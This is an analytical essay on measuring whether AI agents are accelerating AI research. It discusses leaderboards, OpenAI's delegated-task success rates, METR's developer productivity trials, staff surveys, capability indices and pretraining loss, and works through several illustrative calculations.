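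These results deserve more weight than the 0.97, because the agents couldn't tune their methods to the hidden tests and larger models. But Anthropic did not check whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training. It also notes that the tests are only proxies for how models behave in real use.

### Gains that shrink or grow with scale

The models in the speedrun are far smaller than commercial ones, and an improvement's value can depend on model size. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this gain on small models by removing improvements one at a time. The changes they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and they estimated that changes they did not test added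 less than another factor of 10.

Much of the missing gain appears only with more compute. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the results account for a gain of 3,360×. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer contributed 352×, a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7×, and all the other changes together contributed about 2.6×. On a leaderboard for small models, the two most important changes would have looked far less valuable than they were, while small adjustments would have scored well.

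Because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, the choice of baseline also affects how much progress a leaderboard appears to show. If a company invented nothing new but trained larger transformers to reach a harder quality target, its efficiency could still appear to improve 3.7-fold relative to the LSTM, from 7.9× to 29×, with no improvement relative to an earlier transformer.

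One also can't simply multiply gains from separate experiments. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the effects of individual changes and got 21.7×, but together the changes gave only 7.9× because some of them solved the same problems. The speedrun's total of 31× avoids this error because each record builds on the previous script. But a company that adds five ideas from the speedrun to a different training recipe should expect less than the product of their individual gains.

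Muon is the best argument in favour of the speedrun. It is an optimiser, the part of a training program that sets how a model's parameters change after each batch of data. Muon adjusts each change so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. It came from people working on a small public contest and first appeared on the leaderboard as record 3, long before AI companies released large models trained with it, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

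Even Muon's gain seems to depend on the setting. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) gives 5,625 steps for AdamW, the standard optimiser, on the speedrun's step-counting track. The tuned Muon recipe there needs about 3,250, so it is 1.7 times as fast. In a different setup, with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, ordinary Muon was only about 10% faster than AdamW. A modified version was 20–30% faster, and its lead grew during training. It also reached a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion parameters. Later work apparently recovered some of the advantage that simply transferring Muon to larger models would have lost.

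Some of the difference between settings may come from tuning. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), one poor choice of learning schedule raised the loss of a small Muon model by 0.038. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that Muon beat AdamW by 0.03 to 0.20 in small models, so careless tuning could hide the smallest of these gains or create a false one of similar size. The same paper found that the amount of initial training data determines which optimiser does better after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular uses. A lower loss at the end of the speedrun may therefore not lead to a better finished model.

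Muon, which METR uses as the example of a breakthrough in its classification, shows that a leaderboard can reveal an important improvement. But it was one of 77 records, and a plain count would give it the same weight as a software update. Re-testing the most promising records at two or three larger sizes would help distinguish improvements like Muon from software updates, although each test would take far more compute than the 86-second run that set the record.

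## Finished research tasks and researchers' own estimates

AI companies can also measure how much of the work their researchers give agents every day gets finished. This is closer to what a company needs from its agents than a record in a public contest. Companies can also ask researchers how much faster they work with AI, but a randomised trial in 2025 showed that such estimates can be very wrong.

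### How OpenAI scores delegated tasks

OpenAI uses an AI agent to classify the tasks that its researchers give to coding agents. The classifier judges whether each task succeeded and estimates how long a person would have needed. OpenAI groups tasks by that estimate and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome.

EconoTimes gives the November report's success rates for agents working without human intervention:

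| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so the rates may not match those in its September report. In the September data, people intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction is essential to that definition, because agents working alone completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October.

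A simple calculation shows how success rates relate to time saved. Suppose that instructing an agent and checking its work takes a tenth as long as doing the task by hand, and that the researcher does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. With a success rate of p, the average task then takes this fraction of its old time:

time with agents ÷ time by hand = 0.1 + (1 − p)

At a 13% success rate, the researcher works about 1.03 times as fast as before. This rises to about 1.15 times at 23% and about 1.56 times at 46%. Real gains are larger when a quick correction fixes a failing attempt, or when the researcher does something else while the agent runs. They are smaller when a wrong result passes the check.

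Leaving out uncertain outcomes could distort the success rate in either direction. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, 40 have uncertain outcomes, and the agents succeed on 46% of the other 60. The reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. Open-ended research probably has uncertain outcomes more often than bug fixes do, so the published rates may mostly reflect more clear-cut work.

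Classifier mistakes matter most when success is rare. If the classifier mislabelled 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a reported success rate of 13% would mean a true rate of about 4%, while a reported 46% would mean about 45%. Such errors would make the improvement since March look smaller than it was.

### The tasks researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. People tend to hand over harder work as agents improve, and this can hide progress. An invented example shows how:

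| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Success on clearly specified tasks | 40% | 60% |
| Success on vague tasks | 10% | 25% |
| Share of delegated tasks that are vague | 20% | 75% |
| Overall success | 34% | 34% |

The agents improved at both kinds of task, but the overall rate did not change. Grouping tasks by length does not solve this problem, because a vague three-hour task and a clear one fall into the same group.

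*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that people do become more ambitious. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. If OpenAI's researchers also became more ambitious, the company's agents probably improved more than the success rates suggest.

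Selection can also exaggerate progress. Researchers learn what agents are bad at and may stop asking for it, which raises the success rate even if the agents stay the same. A company could separate these effects by keeping a random sample of old tasks and giving them to each new model. It would have to restore the code and data as they were at the time and make sure the new model had not seen the solutions.

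A success rate also doesn't measure what share of the work agents do. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports Anthropic's figure for this share. If the share doubled while the success rate stayed the same, agents would be contributing much more to research. But the share doesn't measure how often the results are good, so a company would need to publish both figures.

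In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, Google finds no significant acceleration of AI R&D as a whole, but says that AI is automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate each company's internal time horizon, based on real tasks, and compared it with the horizons that benchmarks and forecasts imply. The table shows how many times longer the implied horizons are at 80% success:

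| Source of the implied horizon | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score of the matching model | 33× | 41× |
| AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project | 111× | 114× |
| Capability scores of the best models, 1 September | 133× | 177× |

The last row starts from an implied horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by Naam's ratios gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

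Twelve minutes seems very short for agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, but OpenAI's published rates support a figure of that size. METR's horizons come from a curve in which each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by the same amount. If we treat OpenAI's two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the log-odds in October are −0.16 and −0.62, so each doubling lowers them by 0.46. Success reaches 50% at log-odds of zero and 80% at 1.39. The same calculation for March gives:

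| Success rate | Task length, March | Task length, October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are rough because they lie far outside the range of the data. If the October success rate for longer tasks were two percentage points higher or lower, the 80% length would be about 10 or 24 minutes, respectively. Still, the table helps explain why Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast. At 50% success, the length doubled about every five months, while at 80% it hardly grew. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones.

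Naam lists three objections to the comparison: the capability index may not be the right measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some real tasks are impossible.

The objection about the index is partly valid because the 26.7-hour figure comes from converting a capability score into a time horizon, not from timing people on a set of tasks. The conversion may also be less accurate for the newest models. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of 33 to eliminate even the smallest gap in Naam's table.

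A lead by Anthropic could affect the comparison with the best models, but not the comparison that matches each company's data to its own model's capability score. If Naam used the same internal horizons for both comparisons, the difference between the best models and the matching ones accounts for a factor of about four. The remaining gap is 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

Impossible tasks can substantially lower the 80% length. If 15% of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate are impossible, the 80% length for the rest rises from 16 minutes to about 34. If 30% are impossible, it rises to about 1.3 hours, and no agent could succeed on 80% of all the tasks. Even 1.3 hours is only about a twentieth of 26.7 hours.

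The rules for counting success also affect the result. In an Anthropic study of how customers used Claude, reported by The Decoder, success through the API fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In the Claude app, where people can correct mistakes as they go, Anthropic estimated that success would stay above 50% for tasks of up to about 19 hours. The tasks and users also differed, but Anthropic attributed the gap to these corrections. OpenAI's unassisted rate excludes any task in which a person intervened, even if the agent needed only a short comment.

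The two kinds of horizon also measure human time differently. METR timed people with relevant expertise on many of its benchmark tasks, while OpenAI relies on its classifier's estimates. In Epoch AI's Codex study, different models' estimates of this kind typically differed by up to a factor of 2.5.

The two quantities therefore share a unit but are not directly comparable, so Naam's ratios don't measure how much benchmarks exaggerate ability. Several differences of two- to fivefold could together explain much of a 33-fold gap. Naam's argument is stronger as a warning about forecasts. OpenAI's researchers can't yet count on an agent to finish a single day's work without help, yet someone could infer from a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, or more than three working days, that a researcher can leave an agent alone with a three-day project.

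### METR's randomised trial

A success rate measures how often agents finish a task, but not how much time they save. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured this directly for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task.

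The trial covered 246 tasks of about two hours each, for which METR paid $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long they worked on each task, including changes requested by reviewers, and usually recorded their screens. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

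| Estimate | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterward that it had cut their time by 20%. They worked at 0.84 times their speed without AI but estimated 1.25 times, which was too high by a factor of about 1.5. Experience did little to correct them, since their estimate after the study was close to their forecast.

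The trial avoided a major problem with code counts. Developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so longer code or smaller pull requests could not make them look faster. But the slowdown may not apply to other work. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The developers already knew the projects well, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other nine. They stressed that AI could still be useful in other settings and that later models might speed up the same developers.

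### Why METR could not repeat it cleanly

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

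The results suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both later intervals include zero. METR considers them only very weak evidence about the size of the change, mainly because so many developers declined to take part or withheld tasks. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand, the kind of task on which AI saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

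Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This can hide a large time saving. Suppose three tasks take 2, 4 and 12 hours by hand and AI halves each time. The average falls from 6 hours to 3. If developers abandon the longest task whenever they can't use AI, the average without AI is also 3 hours, and AI appears to save no time.

Timing was also less reliable because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* re-examined the data and found speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the assumptions about missing tasks and developers. One combined estimate, which used assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high speedups, was 20%. This suggests AI sped up these developers'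 work only modestly in late 2025, although agents have improved greatly since.

METR has considered other designs. Giving all developers the same tasks would stop them from choosing tasks that suit AI, but the tasks might not resemble their normal work. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would stop them from keeping particular tasks out of the study. But it would discourage even more of the developers who rely on AI from taking part, and it would need more participants to detect the same effect.

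### What Anthropic's staff report

Surveys need no control group, so companies can keep running them after trials become impractical. In an early survey by Anthropic, engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. Later estimates from the company's staff were much higher:

| Survey | Reported productivity compared with working without AI |
|---|---|
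| Early survey | 1.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | median 2×, mean 2.5× |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | about 4× |
| Later in 2026 | about 12× |

The Opus 4.6 figures came from 16 people, whose reported gains ranged from 30% to 700%. If only one person answered 700%, leaving out that answer would lower the mean gain from 152% to about 115%.

In its safety case for Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers. It did so because the model had reached the top of most of the company's tests for autonomous work, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*.

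METR found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the question framing and the lack of detail in the answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

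A small survey can miss disagreement even when all its respondents agree. If all 16 people in a random sample say that a model cannot replace a junior researcher, up to 17% of all staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence. Those who disagree might be the people who have found the most effective ways to use the model. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options, along with other evidence that would show changes earlier.

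The wording of a question can also change the answer. In the Redwood Research post on the 4× figure, Greenblatt distinguishes uplift from how much longer people's current tasks would take without AI. The engineer in the earlier example, whose pull requests now take one hour instead of five, would need 24 hours to do a day's four documents and four pull requests by hand, and so could truthfully report a threefold speedup. But the engineer would have chosen different work without AI, so AI multiplies the value of a day's output by only about 2.2.

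Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview gave an uplift of about 1.55×. Taken literally as serial uplift, 4× would make overall AI progress about 1.8 times as fast in Greenblatt's formula, and 12× would make it nearly three times as fast. In November, Anthropic still said a doubling might be imminent. Either its staff overestimate their gains, they mean a different quantity, or the formula gives too much weight to labour.

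The survey respondents are different people from the participants in METR's trial and used much better tools, so there is no good reason to expect the same error in their estimates. If the error were the same, dividing by the factor of 1.5 from 2025 would lower the survey figures from 4× to about 2.7× and from 12× to about 8×.

In METR's May survey, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast that it would do so by 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group it studied, perhaps because they knew about the gap between perceived and measured productivity. An early look at some respondents' published work suggested that the highest estimates were overstated.

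### What researchers would give up for agents

OpenAI asked its researchers a less direct question about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. According to EconoTimes, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. People may find this easier to judge than an abstract multiplier because they already have some idea of what losing colleagues or compute would mean.

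Greenblatt's formula can turn these answers into rough estimates of uplift. If a team with agents and 70% of its compute is as productive as one without agents and with all its compute, then:

uplift^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 = 1

This gives an uplift of about 1.34×. The headcount answer implies that agents help about as much as having 1.67 times as many people, which corresponds to a smaller serial uplift.

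By the same formula, a researcher with a 4× uplift should be willing to give up about 82% of the team's compute, and one with a 12× uplift about 95%. The formula may not hold for cuts this large, and people may exaggerate how much a loss would hurt. The survey was also hypothetical and covered a different company from the 4× and 12× estimates. Even so, its results fit an uplift below 2× much better than they fit Anthropic's figures.

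Company records can be used to check self-reports. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The rise therefore can't be explained by the most productive people adopting AI first. However, the tools, the company and the employees' experience all changed over the same period, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

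Wilmers and colleagues also found that checking agents' work could take up a large part of the time saved. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. People who judge their productivity by how quickly an agent responds may not count this time. Survey designers could reduce the problem by asking about a recent project, including the hours spent writing instructions, checking output and fixing it, and then comparing the answers with activity logs.

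## Whether capability scores show AI speeding up research

A company's staff may misjudge how much agents help them, but if research has sped up, the company's models should improve faster than before. This can be checked with capability indices, which score finished models, and with pretraining loss, which is measured after the first stage of training. Capability scores at Anthropic and pretraining loss at OpenAI have both begun to improve faster, but it is much harder to show that AI caused the change.

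### Turning many benchmarks into one score

A single benchmark works only over a limited range, because weak models score near zero on it and strong ones near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range by linking benchmarks through the models that took several of them. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who sat different exams:

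expected score = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the AI model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, or how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A program chooses all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version of this statistical model. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this version gives better-justified margins of error.

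Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 should score 27%, and models at 140, 150 and 160 should score 50%, 73% and 88%. Once ability passes the benchmark's difficulty, equal steps in ability produce smaller and smaller gains in the raw score.

The formula depends only on differences in ability, so someone has to choose the units. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This choice can't create or hide an acceleration, since stretching the scale multiplies the old and new rates by the same factor.

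The shape of the scale matters more. One can replace θ with a different function of ability, adjust the curve to match, and predict exactly the same benchmark scores. In this invented example, a company's best model scores 130, 140 and 160 in successive years:

| Scale | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Second-year gain relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 130 | 140 | 160 | 2× |
| 2^((θ − 130)/10) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 6× |
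| log₂((θ − 120)/10) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1× |

We can't determine from the benchmark data which scale is right. The usual scale has a practical advantage because the best scores on it followed a fairly straight line for long periods, so a change in slope breaks a regular pattern. But "twice as fast" is meaningful only relative to a particular scale.

Capability scores also become less reliable as models approach 100% on a benchmark. In the example with a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 51% adds 0.4 points of ability, while going from 97% to 98% adds about 4, so a few faulty questions can noticeably change a strong model's capability score.

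Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether other measures had accelerated too. It compared ECI with METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics results and an index based on WeirdML, a machine learning test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and checked how well they predicted later models' results. ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had accelerated. Two separate straight lines described these three best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones.

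WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. The three measures that accelerated heavily test programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of general progress than agreement among three unrelated tests would be.

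### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. AECI includes models that Anthropic has not released, whereas Epoch has to wait until a model is public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), unreleased models are dated from the day most employees got access. This removes the delay between internal use and public launch, but outsiders can't recalculate the scores.

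METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results, each relative to the trend from March 2024 to October 2025:

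| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9× |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5× to 2.8× |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |

A speedup of 1.9× means that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. METR's overall judgement was about 2×, though it would not be surprised by 1.3× or 3×. The confidence interval covers only random error within the chosen method. The third row shows how much the estimate depends on the method, and its lower end implies hardly any acceleration.

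METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4×. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9× exaggerates the change. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case adding those companies may hide part of a real change. The two figures may also measure different things, since one company can speed up by adopting methods its competitors already use, without much change in the field as a whole.

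The access also gave METR figures to compare with Anthropic's own account. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97×. The agreement is reassuring about the size of the speedup, but all these estimates rely on Anthropic's data.

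According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The redactions included most of the evidence METR found most informative. During the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

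### One better model or a faster trend

Anthropic's Mythos models scored far above its earlier ones, but a single jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose scores rise steadily by 15 points a year, with an additional one-off gain of 8 points in the middle of the latest year. A straight line fitted to models released at even intervals during that year would rise by 27 points a year, 1.8 times the steady rate.

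Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could fit a step up at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. The internal models continue the steeper rise, so they don't fit that pattern. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7× to 1.9×.

A jump and a faster trend could both be real. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of posts on the discussion site LessWrong, refitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a change in slope. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times when the change began ten weeks later to give researchers time to start using the new model. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5× for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2×.

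The refits depend on a few points with large margins of error, and dprkay also says the pattern could be noise. The index may also tend to produce straight lines, because benchmark designers respond to new models and companies train for new benchmarks. Neither possibility rules out a faster pace, but there are too few data points to choose between a lasting 1.9× and a jump followed by about 1.6×. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump adds to progress only once.

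### How much of the change came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025. In Cotra's reading of the assessment, AI mainly explains why progress is still fast, and Anthropic redacted METR's grounds for that view.

METR found that AI could not yet produce major advances by itself in the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Most of AI's contribution must therefore have come from helping people work faster.

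METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the simplest alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli objects that a larger supply of compute for experiments could explain part of it, which could cut AI's own share to about 44%. One could still credit AI with some of the rest, because the extra compute would have been less useful without enough labour to design experiments.

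Attribution can change the picture as much as the measured pace does. If we treat the shares as logarithmic, a measured pace of 1.9× and a share of 80% mean that AI contributed a factor of 1.9^0.8, or 1.67:

| Measured pace | AI's factor at an 80% share | AI's factor at a 44% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 1.31× | 1.16× |
| 1.9× | 1.67× | 1.33× |
| 2.8× | 2.28× | 1.57× |

AI alone accounts for more than a doubling only at the top of METR's confidence interval, combined with the 80% share. Whether a doubling can be attributed to AI therefore depends on whether AI has to account for the whole factor of two or only for most of the change.

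Hiring is another possible cause. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, one as the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI factor that is redacted in the public version, so readers can't see one of the main alternatives. People inside the company evidently disagree about the cause.

### Whether reasoning training arrived late

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's report with a rival account in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). The best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Most of this acceleration was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's trend did not change then. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in the ordinary ECI.

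Each company's pace doubled only once. If reasoning training had caused the first acceleration and coding agents the second, a company that benefited from both might be moving four times as fast as before. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's doubling couldn't simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving later than at OpenAI.

This account explains METR's lower estimate for all developers well. OpenAI had already sped up during most of METR's baseline period, so including its models should make the earlier trend steeper and the later change smaller. If Anthropic's models determined the overall trend after October 2025, the estimates of 1.9× for Anthropic and 1.4× for all developers imply that the earlier trend for all developers was about 1.36 times as steep as Anthropic's own.

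The timing fits nostalgebraist's explanation less well. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before METR's break, so the large gains would have to have come from a later expansion or improvement of that training. METR's finding about compute may narrow this down. Mowshowitz quotes METR as having seen training compute figures for each domain, including reinforcement learning. If faster growth in that compute did not cause the acceleration, most of it must have come from better methods.

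METR thinks AI explains why progress is still fast, which partly answers the argument that new training methods are responsible. New training methods might bring a burst of easy gains and then fade, whereas better agents could sustain the pace. But OpenAI's faster trend also stayed roughly straight after 2024, when agents could do little research. Anthropic's faster trend has lasted only about a year, which is still too short to tell which explanation is right.

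Davidson (2026) replies differently in *Updates from METR report*, arguing that if AI did not cause the faster progress, the same research effort must have begun to produce more, for example because reinforcement learning opened up easier improvements. This doesn't refute nostalgebraist, but it makes the explanation less comforting, because improving AI would then be easier than people thought, and more automated research could have a larger effect.

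Grendel1209 doubts METR's conclusion because OpenAI's models are close to Anthropic's, yet OpenAI's data on its own research show no comparable gain in experiments. But companies with similar models can be progressing at different rates. If one company starts ten points behind and gains 29 points a year while the other gains 15, it leads by only four points after a year. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in a similar way, after a period of faster growth. OpenAI's experiment count is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic, though it would be stronger if OpenAI had adopted equally good agents and its models' progress had not sped up at all.

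### From a doubling to tenfold researcher uplift

Cotra accepts METR's figures and works backwards to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. The argument has four steps:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute | Effective compute is growing about twice as fast |
| 2 | Training compute keeps growing at its old rate | Compute multipliers grow about 2.5–3× as fast |
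| 3 | Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute has not sped up | Researcher uplift is the square of the gain in multipliers |
| 4 | Each new multiplier takes more work to find, and hiring has not sped up | The required uplift keeps rising and may now be about 10× |

Cotra widens the range to 2–3× between the second and third steps because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. Squaring this range gives an uplift of 4× to 9×.

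The chain assumes that research did not become easier for some other reason. If reinforcement learning made improvements much easier to find, compute multipliers could appear faster without any increase in labour. The third step also excludes the extra experiment compute that Tadepalli thinks likely. Multipliers growing 2.5 times as fast would require an uplift of 6.25×, or only 3.1× if experiment compute is also double its old trend.

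Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research, since labour seems to have doubled the pace while growth in compute stayed the same. That inference depends on AI having caused the acceleration. Someone who doubts this can still believe that compute is a severe bottleneck, and therefore that no realistic uplift could have doubled the pace. Davidson accepts that compute may become a more serious limit later.

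The fourth step can be illustrated with an invented example. Suppose the combined research effort from people and compute normally has to double every year to keep multipliers arriving at a steady rate. If they arrive 2.5 times as fast, easy ideas also run out 2.5 times as fast, so effort has to grow about 5.7-fold a year. Hiring and compute still supply a doubling, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of 2.8. Because labour has only half the weight, researcher uplift has to rise eightfold a year. An uplift that starts at 6.25× would have to reach 10.5× after three months and 50× after a year.

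This counts against the view that AI has driven the whole acceleration since October 2025. Even Anthropic's staff report only about 12×. Either the difficulty of finding ideas grows more slowly than in the example, or AI became the main cause only recently. METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025 fits the second explanation.

Cotra says the 10× estimate fits the staff's 12× surprisingly well. Given how unreliable such reports have been, the match adds little support. The calculation is more useful in reverse, because a good measurement of uplift would show how much of the acceleration AI could explain. The table uses Cotra's equal weights and Greenblatt's assumption that algorithms normally supply two thirds of progress, and it ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

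| Source of the estimate | Researcher uplift | Pace of compute multipliers | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's estimate from code | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| Anthropic's survey on Mythos Preview | 4× | 2× | 1.7× |
| Later reports from Anthropic staff | 12× | 3.5× | 2.6× |

METR's main estimate and 80% share give a factor of 1.67, which the survey's 4× would explain. With Kwa's 2.5×, other causes would have to explain more of the acceleration. The 12× figure implies faster progress than METR measured, so on these assumptions it is probably too high or applies only to the most recent months.

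### Pretraining loss as a second measure

Companies train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then makes it better at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next.

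Loss does not saturate the way a benchmark does, and measuring it does not require choosing a set of exam questions. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same hidden sample of its own code. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The model's typical probability for the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year at the old rate and rises by about 17% a year at the new one.

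METR calls the acceleration very striking because standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in effective compute removes a fixed share of the loss that a better model could still avoid, so the same growth in compute removes less loss each year.

The sevenfold figure does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. If loss follows a scaling law, it can fall seven times as fast only if the logarithm of effective compute grows at least seven times as fast. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Fitting seven such years into one would multiply effective compute by 9^7, or almost five million, which is not believable. The earlier rate was probably unusually low, or the test sample responds to something besides general efficiency.

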